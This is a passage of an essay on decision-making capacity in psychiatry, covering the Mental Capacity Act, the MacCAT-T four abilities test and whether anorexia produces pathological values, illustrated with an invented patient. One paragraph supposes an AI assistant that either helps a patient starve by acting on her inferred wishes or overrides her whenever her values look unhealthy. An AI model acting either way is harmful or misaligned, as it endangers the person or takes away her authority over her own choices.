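# Decision-making capacity and authenticity in psychiatry, and whether an AI could use the same tests

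## What a capacity judgement decides

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In medicine, it usually determines who makes the final decision. When a patient with capacity refuses a treatment, her doctors have to respect the refusal, even if she will die as a result. American lawyers and doctors often use an older word, competence, for the same status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the idea developed alongside the doctrine of informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century. Before then, doctors often assumed that a patient who turned down a beneficial treatment was incapable of deciding, and overrode her. The right to choose created a need for a fair way to tell which patients could exercise it.

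An assessor who wrongly judges that a person has capacity leaves unprotected someone who can't decide for himself, while one who wrongly judges that a person lacks it takes away his power to direct his own life.

A capacity judgement decides whether a patient can make a particular decision herself. If she can't, there is a second question of who should decide for her and by what standard. English law keeps the two questions apart, so a doctor may not conclude that a patient lacks capacity just because the treatment would do her good. The abilities behind capacity come in degrees, but the judgement has to be yes or no, because a patient either has the final say over a treatment such as a feeding tube or doesn't. Assessors therefore draw a line somewhere, and a patient just below it loses the final say entirely.

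A patient's wishes still matter when someone else makes the decision for her. They bear on how well any treatment will go for her. There are also practical reasons to hold back, since forced treatment may fail if she resists it, and a patient with a long illness will probably need to trust the same doctors again next year.

### The shared rules

Assessors in many Western countries follow much the same rules. In England and Wales, most of these rules are at the start of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The law presumes that an adult has capacity, and anyone who thinks an adult lacks it must prove this. Before treating someone as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help that person decide.

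Professionals can't use the presumption of capacity as a reason not to assess someone when there is a legitimate doubt about her capacity. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025) cite a judge's warning to this effect in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update*, a barristers' guide to where the official guidance is out of date.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official 2007 guidance, gives the example of Paul, who won compensation after a severe head injury and planned to spend it on villas and chauffeured cars. He could handle everyday money but didn't understand that the award had to pay for his future care, so the court appointed someone to manage the large sums and left him in charge of the small ones. In another example, the daughter of Mr Elliott, aged 87, accepted that he could choose to keep living alone.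 Two months later he broke his leg and became confused and depressed in hospital, and the staff had to consider afresh whether he could make that choice.

Neither an unwise decision nor a diagnosis is enough to show incapacity. A surgeon may think a Jehovah's Witness is badly mistaken to refuse a blood transfusion, but the patient is choosing by her own values, and a right to decide would mean little if it covered only popular choices. Many psychiatric patients can make most or all of their own medical choices, so the assessor has to show that the illness affects the particular decision.

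Writers still disagree about whether patients should need greater decision-making ability when the stakes are higher. If a mistaken refusal would kill the patient and a mistaken consent would only inconvenience her, it seems reasonable to require more ability before letting her refuse. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock give the usual rationale, that capacity rules exist to balance freedom against protection. Critics reply that higher risks don't change a person's abilities, and that a patient who is able to decide about a treatment should be free to accept or refuse it. Craigie and Davies (2018) report in *Problems of Control* that English law now requires more ability only where higher stakes make the decision itself more complex.

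### The English test

Under sections 2 and 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can't make a decision for herself if she is unable to do any one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision, which includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing
- retain that information, though a short time can be enough
- use or weigh it as part of the process of making the decision
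- communicate the decision, by talking, sign language or any other means

The inability must also come from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". If something else explains it, the person doesn't lack capacity under the Act. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), so a judge can find incapacity despite a good deal of doubt.

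Under the 2007 Code, assessors look for an impairment first and then test the person's abilities. In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed this order in *A Local Authority v JB*. Assessors should first ask whether the person can make the decision, and ask why only if she can't. Ruck Keene and colleagues note that the Code still has the old order and that assessors should follow the court. The order matters a lot in psychiatry, because an assessor who starts from a diagnosis of anorexia already has a reason to doubt the patient before asking her anything.

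In anorexia, the most important part of the capacity test is whether the person can "use or weigh" information, and the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* uses the illness as its example. A person with anorexia may understand what not eating will do to her, but "their compulsion not to eat might be too strong for them to ignore". The Code also distinguishes unwise decisions, which people have a right to make, from decisions that rest on an inability to weigh the information, though the two can look identical to someone at the bedside.

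### Who decides, and by what standard

In many places, a relative decides for a patient who lacks capacity. In England, the decision normally falls to the professional proposing the treatment, who must first take reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity. If the patient has appointed an attorney for such decisions, or a court has appointed a deputy, that person decides instead. A valid refusal that the patient wrote in advance still binds the doctors. If people can't agree, the Court of Protection can rule.

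Whoever decides must act in the patient's best interests, and section 4 of the Act requires more than following the doctor's opinion of what is good for her. The decision-maker must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and encourage her to take part in the decision. The decision-maker must also take into account what she wants and feels now, what she wanted before, and which of her values and beliefs would probably affect her choice if she had capacity. Where practicable, this includes consulting the people who care for her. In *Aintree v James* (2013), Lady Hale held that the purpose of the best interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

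The decision-maker must also consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well. Staff may restrain a patient only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to that harm.

This is easiest to apply to someone like a man with advanced dementia, whose family can describe what he cared about for sixty years. But if a patient fell ill as a child and the illness changed what she cares about, her present wishes may conflict with the values she would have with capacity, and nobody has ever known her as a healthy adult. This problem with her values comes up again after an assessor has found that she lacks capacity, when someone has to work out her best interests.

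### Treatment under detention law

Doctors can also treat a psychiatric patient against her will without anyone deciding whether she has capacity. Section 63 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* lets them treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, so long as the approved clinician in charge gives or directs the treatment. Craigie and Davies point out that this power doesn't depend on a finding of incapacity, so a patient who passes every part of the capacity test can still be treated. The power doesn't cover unrelated physical illness. If she also had cancer, whether she could refuse surgery would depend on her capacity in the ordinary way. Separate safeguards apply to more contested treatments such as electroconvulsive therapy.

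Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all allow doctors to hospitalise a patient without her consent if she is at risk of harm because of a mental disorder, according to *International comparison of physicians' attitudes toward refusal of treatment*.

Capacity will soon matter somewhat more in English detention law. The Mental Health Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025, but it amends the 1983 Act, which remains the source of the powers (Hempsons, *The Mental Health Act 2025*). Detention will require clear evidence of a risk of serious harm (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Under the new treatment rules, clinicians will have to work through a checklist that includes the patient's wishes, feelings and beliefs (Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson, *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes*, 2026).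 Outside emergencies, they will also need both a "compelling reason" and a second doctor's certificate before medicating someone who has capacity and refuses. Doctors will therefore still be able to override a capable refusal, but less easily. The lawyers don't expect the changes to start coming into force before 2028 or 2029.

### Anorexia nervosa, and Anna

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which people restrict what they eat, become dangerously underweight and still want to be thinner. It is often chronic and can kill. Many patients are reluctant to recover, which is unusual for a serious illness. Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell (2017), in *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, report that between 20 and 51 per cent of inpatients leave treatment early, and that few patients seek help on their own initiative.

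Their explanation is that the illness is ego-syntonic, which means that the patient experiences its aims as her own. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values* gives the example of someone who prizes discipline and may take her low weight as proof that she has it. In one study that Gregertsen and colleagues review, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and one as an enemy. In the friendly letters, they in effect thanked it for security, confidence and a sense of being good at something. In a Norwegian study, 27 of 36 women said that appreciating such benefits got in the way of wanting to recover.

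But the letters to the enemy were just as heartfelt. Patients hated the illness, felt it had tricked them, and counted the friends and years they had lost to it. In another study, a participant described wanting to recover and not wanting to in the same sentence. Some people with experience of the illness therefore dislike the label "ego-syntonic". *'Terminal anorexia'*, a paper written from lived experience, argues that nobody can experience something so distressing as harmonious with herself. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* makes a more cautious claim that seems closer to the evidence. It says that some patients experience some of their symptoms as ego-syntonic, and that many are unsure which of their traits belong to them and which to the disorder. The term describes part of what many patients feel, but an assessor can't assume that it describes a particular patient.

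Anna, an invented patient, is 24 and has had anorexia since she was 14. Her body mass index is 12, which for a woman 1.65 metres tall means a weight of about 33 kilograms. A healthy adult's index is at least 18.5. Her doctors want to feed her through a tube. Anna can state that she may die without it, and she doesn't want to die, but she refuses because she finds gaining weight worse than dying.

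Real patients have said much the same. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with anorexia. One said she didn't really want to die: "it's just I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing".

### False beliefs, loss of control and altered values

An illness can affect a choice by giving the patient false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who can repeat her surgeons' warning that she may die without an amputation, but talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She has the information but doesn't believe it applies to her. Anna's case is different because she doesn't insist that her weight is healthy. If she did, most tests of capacity would cover her case.

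An illness can also weaken control. Some of the patients Tan and her colleagues studied found it very hard to eat or accept treatment even when they wanted to. English courts consider this under "use or weigh", and Craigie and Davies show that the courts can find severe difficulty sufficient, without a total loss of control. If Anna wanted the tube but panicked each time a nurse brought it, weakened control would be the natural description of her problem.

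The illness can also change what the patient values. Anna's refusal follows logically from her view that gaining weight is worse than dying. She understands the facts, compares the options and prefers one. On this description, the only thing wrong with her decision is the value it starts from, and the rule about unwise choices exists to stop assessors from rejecting a decision on that ground. Anyone who wants to overrule her has to explain why her value deserves less protection than the Jehovah's Witness's, and answering "because it's anorexia" comes very close to inferring incapacity from a diagnosis.

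It may be impossible to tell which description is true of her. In later work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hope and colleagues found that patients use different words for the same experience at different times. A patient may feel fat while knowing that she isn't, and have no good way to explain that to a doctor who asks for reasons. She may have come up with "I would rather risk death than gain weight" during the conversation, as a logical answer her doctor would accept, without having held that preference before. If Anna is doing this, her stated value is a poor guide to why she is refusing.

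Anyone who builds an AI to act for other people faces a similar problem. Value learning means building an AI that infers what its principal (the person or body it acts for) wants and acts on that inference. If Anna asked such an AI to plan her meals, it could correctly infer that she wants to lose weight and, by acting on that, help her starve. If it instead overrode her whenever her values looked unhealthy, it would treat her much as doctors treated patients before capacity tests existed. Psychiatrists and judges have spent decades on the question of when to act on what a person says she wants. How much of their practice an AI could use depends partly on how well that practice works for patients like Anna.

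## The four abilities test and the case for keeping values out of it

American clinicians who assess capacity mostly use a test that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed in 1988. The assessor checks whether a patient can understand the facts about a treatment, accept that they apply to her, reason with them and state a choice. If she can do all four, she has capacity, whatever her values are.

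*The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (Appel, 2023) starts the test's history with *Canterbury v. Spence*, a leading 1972 American case on informed consent. Loren Roth, Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz published an early set of tests in 1977, and several other writers later published their own. *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) combined the legal standards into four related skills.

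In 1988, Appelbaum and Grisso treated competence as something only a court could formally settle. The clinician's job was to gather information and decide whether the case needed a court. In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007), Appelbaum wrote that doctors should usually make the judgement themselves, because sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring both medicine and the courts to a halt. The four abilities stayed the same, but the judgement of the doctor applying them is now often final.

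### What each ability requires

To express a choice, a patient has to say which option she wants. Appelbaum suggests asking whether she has decided and, if she hasn't, what is making it hard. Someone who keeps reversing her decision because of a psychiatric or neurological condition may fail. The standard is low, since the choice only has to stay stable long enough to be carried out, and an assessor can check this by repeating the question a few minutes later. Appelbaum and Grisso called it "clearly wrong" to treat a patient's unwillingness to answer as inability, although Appel reports that many practitioners now do so.

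Understanding means grasping the facts that matter to the decision. The assessor asks the patient to explain in her own words what is wrong with her, what the doctors recommend, and the benefits and risks of each option, including no treatment. A patient who repeats the doctor's words might only have memorised them. The assessor also has to make sure that someone has given her the information.

Appreciation means believing that those facts are true of oneself. The assessor might ask the patient "What do you believe will happen if you are not treated?" or why she thinks her doctor recommended the treatment. In *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins describes a psychotic patient in intensive care who understands everything the doctors tell him about his illness but doesn't appreciate it, because he believes that he is fine and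 that they aren't doctors. Patients usually fail this test because of delusions or pathological denial, but rejecting the prognosis on religious grounds doesn't count as failure. The drafters of the English Act deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but judges rely on the idea anyway. Appreciation was the largest category of reasons for capacity findings in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, an analysis of court judgments under the Act.

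To show that she can reason, the patient compares the options and explains why she prefers one. Hawkins remarks that many philosophers would hardly recognise this as a test of reasoning, because it takes little more than considering several outcomes and seeing what they imply for one's own concerns. The assessor judges how the patient reached her decision, so she can pass even if other people find the decision unreasonable.

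### Scores without a pass mark

Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague developed a structured interview to assess the four abilities, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). It takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes. The interviewer tells the patient about her condition and the treatment on offer, asks a set of questions, and gives each answer 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if it is partly adequate and 0 if it is inadequate. The maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

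Trained interviewers can score it consistently. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists each rated 39 Greek inpatients and gave almost identical scores. Researchers still use the interview outside psychiatry, as in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, a German study that collected data until November 2024.

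The four maximum scores add up to 20, but the manual provides neither a total score nor a pass mark, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*. Other researchers have proposed cut-offs, but a total could be badly misleading. For example, a man might describe his diagnosis perfectly, compare the treatments sensibly and make a clear choice, but be convinced that the hospital has mixed up his scan with another patient's. He could score 16 out of 20 and still lack capacity, because his other scores don't make up for a zero in appreciation.

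A pass mark for each ability would avoid that problem, but it would fix in advance how much impairment is too much. Appelbaum thinks the threshold should reflect society's judgement about how to balance a patient's freedom against her protection, and that a doctor should aim for the balance a local court would strike. Since a democracy presumes that nearly everyone can decide for themselves, only people at the very bottom of the range should fail. The doctor has to combine the scores with everything else known about the patient.

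Under the disputed "sliding scale", patients need more ability to be judged capable when the stakes are higher. Appelbaum applies it to a woman of 75 who has a gangrenous foot and refuses amputation, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has noticed growing confusion, and she seems depressed. Appelbaum would respect her refusal if she has the four abilities, but would want relatively strong performance on them because she may die. A weaker performance might be enough for her to refuse a minor treatment. He defends the scale as sensible policy, notes that a presidential ethics commission endorsed it, and says many experts think courts behave this way in practice.

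To use the scale, however, someone has to decide which consequences are serious. Anna's doctors regard death as the danger and weight gain as the purpose of treatment, but Anna considers weight gain worse than death. If her doctors demand more ability from her because she may die, they are using their own ranking to set the standard. Most people would share that ranking, but it is still a judgement about what matters.

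### The MacArthur study

Much of the early evidence came from the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which Grisso, Appelbaum and their colleagues published in 1995. They studied patients in hospital with schizophrenia or major depression, as well as cardiac patients and healthy people from the community. They used three interview-based measures, forerunners of the MacCAT-T, to assess understanding of treatment information, perception of one's own disorder and rational thinking about treatment.

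*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* reports that 22 of 92 depressed patients (23.9 per cent) were impaired in at least one ability, and half of those 22 were impaired in appreciation. Appelbaum reports that about half of patients admitted with acute schizophrenia are impaired in at least one ability.

These numbers are good evidence against inferring incapacity from a diagnosis. About half of the patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia, and three-quarters of those with depression, showed no impairment in any of the abilities measured. The numbers are also some evidence that appreciation belongs in the test, since an assessor who checked only whether patients could repeat the facts could have missed some of those 11 depressed patients.

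The study is much less informative about Anna. It had no anorexia group, and the researchers tested for the kinds of impairment they had already defined. A patient whose only difficulty was with what she valued would have counted as unimpaired.

### Anna takes the test

Suppose a psychiatrist uses the MacCAT-T to assess Anna's capacity to decide about the feeding tube. Anna and her answers are invented, but the answers fit the facts of her case.

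| What the psychiatrist checks | Anna's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: the illness | She has anorexia, her body mass index is 12 and her heart could fail | 2 of 2 |
| Understanding: the treatment | A tube through her nose would carry liquid food to her stomach | 2 of 2 |
| Understanding: benefits and risks | It would probably keep her alive; it is unpleasant, and feeding her too fast could be dangerous | 2 of 2 |
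| Appreciation: the illness | She agrees that she is ill and that she could die | 2 of 2 |
| Appreciation: the treatment | She agrees that the tube could save her life | 2 of 2 |
| Reasoning: consequences | With the tube she would live and gain weight; without it she may die | 2 of 2 |
| Reasoning: comparison | Both prospects frighten her, and gaining weight frightens her more | 2 of 2 |
| Reasoning: consequences nobody has mentioned | Friends would tell her how well she looked, and she would hate it | 2 of 2 |
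| Reasoning: whether the choice follows | She refuses because she would rather risk death than gain weight | 2 of 2 |
| Expressing a choice | No tube | 2 of 2 |

Anna fully demonstrates all four abilities. Her refusal might look inconsistent with not wanting to die, but people often give up something they want in order to avoid something they dread. The sliding scale lets her doctors raise the standard because her life is at stake, but she will meet it however high they set it.

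In a longer conversation, the psychiatrist might ask Anna whether she needs some kind of treatment. If she said that other people die at her weight but that her own body has always coped, she would lose points for appreciation. If she agreed to the tube every morning and refused it every afternoon, the psychiatrist might doubt whether she could sustain a choice. But as long as her answers keep showing all four abilities, the test gives the psychiatrist no grounds for overruling her.

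Hawkins uses a very similar case, modelled loosely on the patients that Tan and her colleagues studied. Terence knows that he has anorexia and is dangerously thin, and says he would rather die than put on weight. The MacCAT-T and personal interviews show that he has capacity, so nobody admits him to hospital. Several weeks later he dies in his flat of complications from starvation. Hawkins thinks the test gives the wrong answer about him. Someone who defends the test must either accept the result or find a failure of ability that his answers conceal.

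### Why an assessor should ignore what a patient values

The case for accepting the result begins with the patient's right to make choices that her doctors find strange. Hawkins, who presents this reasoning sympathetically, draws on a lesson of the patients' rights movement, that death can sometimes be a rational choice. If so, an assessor can't conclude that a patient lacks capacity simply because she has chosen death. He has to look for a problem in how she made the choice.

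Philosophers call this a procedural account. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, connect it with respect for a society in which people live by very different values. They imagine a man who needs at least two weeks in hospital but refuses to go because he would have to leave his plants, which are his dearest companions. He accepts that his health may suffer. Many doctors would think his reason for refusing is silly, but if they could overrule him for it, they could also overrule a woman who won't leave a dying dog, or a monk who won't leave his monastery, and the outcome would depend on which attachments the doctor shared.

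Another reason to keep values out of the test is that the assessor is often the doctor whose advice the patient has just turned down. In 29 American jurisdictions, the law requires only one clinician to make the finding. Appel cites research showing that medical teams request capacity assessments disproportionately often for Black and Hispanic inpatients. A doctor who could count a patient's values against her could overrule almost anyone who disagreed firmly enough. A patient can show that she understands her diagnosis by explaining it, but it is much harder to see how she could prove that her values are acceptable.

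Value neutrality works alongside what Hawkins calls diagnostic neutrality, the rule against inferring incapacity from a diagnosis. Together they prevent a doctor from dismissing Anna's refusal on the grounds that people with anorexia always want to be thin.

Hass (2022) argues that assessors can't rationally exclude judgements about a patient's values, and that trying to do so sometimes harms patients. He has a point about the test as clinicians use it, because the sliding scale already depends on a ranking of outcomes. Religious belief raises a similar difficulty. If one patient expects God to heal her foot and another has a delusion that hers is healing, the assessor must decide which kind of disbelief deserves respect. Assessors also draw this line unevenly. According to Appel, someone with a lifelong and sincere distrust of medical science is likely to get the same verdict as someone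 with a psychotic delusion.

The four abilities test isn't perfectly neutral, but its defenders only need it to constrain assessors more than a test that also lets them judge the patient's values. A doctor who must point to a misunderstanding, a delusion or a failure to compare options has much less freedom than one who may also reject the patient's aims.

### Grisso and Appelbaum's reply on anorexia

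In 2006 Tan and her colleagues argued that anorexia could undermine competence by changing what patients valued, and that the usual criteria missed this. Some of their patients knew they might die and preferred that to losing their identity or feeling disgusting. Grisso and Appelbaum replied directly in *Appreciating Anorexia* (2006).

They answered that appreciation already covers much of the problem. They wrote, in a passage that Hermann and colleagues quote, that most failures of appreciation have at their heart "values, applied in a manner that involves a distortion of reality". They had in mind patients with anorexia who are severely underweight but believe they are fat. Such a patient's desire to be thin may well sustain the belief, but because the belief is false, the assessor can find that she lacks capacity without deciding whether thinness is worth wanting.

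This works for many patients. Hawkins accepts that many people with anorexia deny that they are ill or in danger, and that they may fail on appreciation. The reply also gives Anna's psychiatrist a reason to keep asking what Anna expects her life to be like at a healthy weight. If she is certain that everyone she knows would find her repulsive, and can't be persuaded otherwise, her refusal rests on a distorted belief about her future. If she says only that she would hate living in that body, it is harder to find an error, because she may be right, at least for the first few months.

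Hermann and colleagues object that Grisso and Appelbaum conflate values and beliefs. A false belief that one is fat is a good reason to doubt capacity, but it is not the reason Tan and her colleagues gave. Anna places the same value on thinness without holding the false belief. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) want to add a fifth ability. They argue that appreciation can deal with the hard cases only if assessors broaden it so that it effectively includes valuing.

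That seems right, and it creates a problem for the standard view. Anna has appreciation if it means believing the medical facts about oneself. Assessors could widen the definition until she fails, but then they would be judging her values and giving up the protection that neutrality was meant to provide. English assessors may have a little more flexibility. *Broad concepts and messy realities* suggests that "use or weigh" is broad enough to cover problems with valuing or caring as well as belief.

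The reply is more convincing as a prediction about how many patients the test misses. If psychiatrists question patients carefully about their beliefs, they may find a failure of appreciation in most of those who are starving themselves, and very few will be like Anna. Hawkins admits it is hard to say how common such cases are.

### What a new criterion would have to prove

Appelbaum has another defence, which he can use even if the test is wrong about Anna. He is mostly concerned about what happens when a plausible idea becomes a test that thousands of clinicians apply. This defence goes back to his exchange with the philosopher Louis Charland, who had argued that the usual tests neglect patients' emotional capacities. In *Ought we to require emotional capacity as part of decisional competence?* (1998), Appelbaum replied that Charland's argument failed but that there might be stronger ones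 for including emotion. When a later writer proposed judging patients by the coherence of their life stories, Trachsel and Appelbaum responded with *A Narrative Coherence Standard for the Evaluation of Decisional Capacity: Turning Back the Clock*.

Harcarik and colleagues report that he expects anyone who wants to add a criterion to show that it has good sensitivity and specificity and is reliable. A sensitive criterion picks out people who really are impaired, and a specific one doesn't label unimpaired people as incapable. If it is reliable, different assessors are likely to reach the same conclusion about the same person. Without this evidence, a criterion that is correct in theory could still make practice worse.

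Suppose 100 patients have passed the four abilities test, but ten of them can't make the decision because illness has distorted what they value. A new criterion identifies eight of those ten and clears 81 of the other 90. It would classify 89 of the 100 patients correctly, but it would take the decision away from nine people who were able to make it in order to protect eight who weren't. The ratio would be worse if patients like Anna were rarer than one in ten.

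Nobody can calculate the first two figures without already knowing who lacks capacity. Appelbaum himself wrote in 2007 that there was no clear standard against which to measure clinical judgements, and that the various instruments disagreed about which patients were impaired. The problem is worse for a criterion about values, because researchers would have to know whether Anna truly lacks capacity, which is what the two sides disagree about. Reliability is easier to measure, and the MacCAT-T does well on it, but assessors can all agree on Anna's 20 points and still be wrong about her capacity.

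Harcarik and colleagues concede that they have no data on how their fifth ability would perform, and say they would reconsider if it made things worse. But they don't accept the lack of data as a reason to keep the present test. The lack of data does give clinicians a good reason not to start judging values on their own initiative. It gives them much less reason to think the present test is right about Anna, because that test's sensitivity to patients like her is unproven too.

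### The four abilities in American law

When Appelbaum and Grisso published their test in 1988, few states had tried to define capacity for health care in law. Idaho was the first to try, in 1977, and required only that a patient have sufficient "intelligence and awareness". Doctors could therefore adopt the new test without going to a legislature, and Appel thinks this helps explain why it spread so quickly.

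State legislators later wrote parts of the four abilities test into law. In 1993 a national body that drafts model laws proposed defining capacity as the ability to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives of treatment and to make and communicate a decision. Only seven states adopted that model, but others wrote similar definitions or borrowed from it. When Appel reviewed the statutes in 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia defined medical capacity. Ten of these definitions included three or four of Appelbaum and Grisso's abilities, 23 included two, six included one and three included none. Thirty included communicating a choice, while only a few required reasoning.

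Appel used his own proposal to test how hard reform would be. He would have assessors compare a patient's present wishes with the values she was known to hold before, and respect the wishes if they match, even if she can no longer understand the risks or reason about them. Clinicians in 32 jurisdictions would need new legislation before they could work this way. In the other 19, the law either doesn't define capacity or defines it so broadly that they could start without new legislation, though three decades of professional habit might still discourage them.

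His proposal would suit a patient with dementia whose family remembers what she cared about. He notes that Appelbaum and Grisso designed their criteria for people who had once had capacity and then lost it. Anna has been ill since she was 14, so an assessor looking for her earlier adult values would find only ones formed during the illness.

Where Anna lived would also affect what her doctors could do about those values. Virginia's definition covers a patient who can't make an informed decision because of a mental illness that "impairs judgment", and a doctor there could at least argue that anorexia has impaired Anna's judgment. A doctor in Washington would have to show that she can't understand and appreciate her situation because of "cognitive impairment".

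## The claim that anorexia produces pathological values

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Ray Fitzpatrick think a refusal like Anna's may not be competent, however well she reasons, if it rests on a pathological value. They call a value pathological if a mental disorder has created or greatly strengthened it.

If this claim is right, Anna can score 20 out of 20 without anyone examining what is wrong with her decision. But doctors who acted on the claim would be doing something very close to what value neutrality forbids. So it matters a lot whether doctors can establish that the illness produced one of Anna's values, or whether saying so is only a way of disagreeing with her.

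### The 2006 interviews

In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They wanted to identify aspects of thinking that might matter to a patient's competence to refuse treatment. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers had set topics but could follow up on people's answers. Every patient also took the MacCAT-T and filled in five short questionnaires about her psychiatric symptoms.

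Vollmann (2006) notes in *But I Don't Feel It*, one of several commentaries in the same issue, that nobody had used the MacCAT-T with anorexia patients before, and that the researchers already suspected from their clinical work that it might not suit these patients. The researchers analysed the interviews with grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people say instead of starting from a hypothesis.

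The patients generally did well on the MacCAT-T. They understood the illness and its possible consequences, could reason about treatment, and usually accepted that they had a disorder. Tan's interviews included some exceptions. *Pathologizing Values* (Gadsby, 2025) reprints an exchange in which a patient says she won't die "because you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". That patient fails on appreciation, which the existing test already assesses.

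The researchers grouped the difficulties they found into problems with thinking and changes in values. Anorexia affected patients' concentration, beliefs and processing of thoughts in ways that varied from one patient to the next, but they could still perform well on the test. It also affected what they valued. Gadsby writes that being thin can come to matter more to a person with anorexia than school, work, friends and health. For some of Tan's patients, it also mattered more than staying alive.

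Patients also reported that their sense of who they were had changed. If a patient feels that anorexia is part of her identity, she may feel that recovery would mean losing part of herself, and may hear an offer of treatment as an offer to turn her into somebody else. Guidance on consent has since taken findings like these into account. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which sets out an ethical framework for trying implanted electrodes as a treatment, recommends a standard competence interview followed by a long conversation about the patient's motivations, hopes and expectations.

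Vollmann points out that in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia, the MacCAT-T had identified more patients as impaired than clinicians' own judgement did, whereas in anorexia it seemed to identify too few. Tan and her colleagues also found no relationship between the patients' symptom scores, their MacCAT-T scores and the difficulties they described in the interviews. Ten patients are too few for statistics, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that an assessor could use a symptom questionnaire to pick out the patients whose values had changed. The study was also retrospective, so the researchers didn't test patients while they were refusing treatment, when they might have done worse.

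In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* (2006), the philosopher Louis Charland uses the study to argue that the MacCAT-T lacks both face validity (it doesn't look like a plausible measure of competence in these patients) and content validity (it leaves out part of what competence consists of). Patients used their values as reasons when they weighed up treatment, but the test doesn't take values into account. He finds this omission odd, since standard decision theory treats what a person wants as an essential part of any choice.

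The evidence doesn't quite support calling the test invalid. Ten interviews can show that people with very unusual values pass, but not that they ought to fail. Charland himself says that a clash of intuitions lies at the root of the problem. Someone who shares Hawkins's reaction to Terence will think the study exposed a fault in the test, while a defender of value neutrality will think the test worked as it should.

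### From changed values to doubtful competence

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The patient passes the four abilities test and refuses treatment.
2. She refuses because she values thinness above her health or her life. If she had only her other values, she would accept.
3. Her disorder created that value, or gave it its present strength.
4. A value that comes from a disorder doesn't have the authority that a person's own values have.
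5. Her refusal may therefore lack the authority of a competent refusal, even though she passed.

The last step uses "may" because Tan and her colleagues claim only that anorexia can compromise competence in ways the usual tests miss. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* objects to the "sweeping assertion" that patients with anorexia lack capacity. Someone could agree with that objection and still accept all five steps about a particular patient.

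Anna fits the first two steps well. She has full marks, and she doesn't want to die. If she disliked gaining weight only as much as most women of 24 do, she would accept the feeding tube. The third step is plausible, because she has had anorexia for ten years and few people without it would risk death to stay at a BMI of 12. If the fourth step also holds, her psychiatrist has a reason to doubt her competence that doesn't depend on her having misunderstood anything.

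### Whether the value explains the refusal

The second step assumes that a patient refuses because of the value she states. Some refusals have other causes, such as weakened control. Some of Tan's patients struggled to accept treatment even when they wanted it. Another cause is a belief about risk. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a review, reports the argument that people with anorexia are often clear that they don't want to die but may not see death as imminent. If Anna privately thinks that she has months to change her mind, her ranking of death and weight gain doesn't explain her refusal in the way it seems to, and a careful question about timing could reveal a failure of appreciation.

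A patient may also refuse treatment because of how earlier treatment went. Rosiel Elwyn, a researcher who has lived with an eating disorder since the age of eight, describes being restrained, sedated and confined in hospital, and being told repeatedly by clinicians that nothing more could help. In *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa*, Elwyn (2023) writes that knowing of these predictions was at times more of a reason for not engaging with treatment than any medical fact or eating disorder behaviour. A psychiatrist who attributed that refusal to a pathological value would get the cause wrong and overlook things that could be changed, such as how staff treated the patient and what they said about the chances of recovery.

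This doesn't refute the argument, but it means the argument applies to fewer patients. Anna's doctors would have to rule out despair, fear of the ward and a mistaken idea of the timescale before they could say that her refusal comes from her values.

### Inferring the disorder from the value

Tan and her colleagues' evidence that anorexia produces an intense valuing of thinness is that the two occur together. As Gadsby summarises their case, this value is almost confined to people with the diagnosis. They didn't have it before they fell ill, they lose it when they recover, and it is stronger when the disorder is worse. In most of medicine this would be good evidence. If a rash appears with an infection, spreads as the infection gets worse and fades when the infection clears, the infection probably caused the rash.

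But doctors can detect an infection without looking at the rash. Gadsby objects that the diagnosis of anorexia is not independent of the value in this way. Anyone who valued thinness as intensely as these patients do would starve herself to achieve it, and would then meet the criteria for anorexia. The value and the diagnosis would therefore occur together whatever had caused the value.

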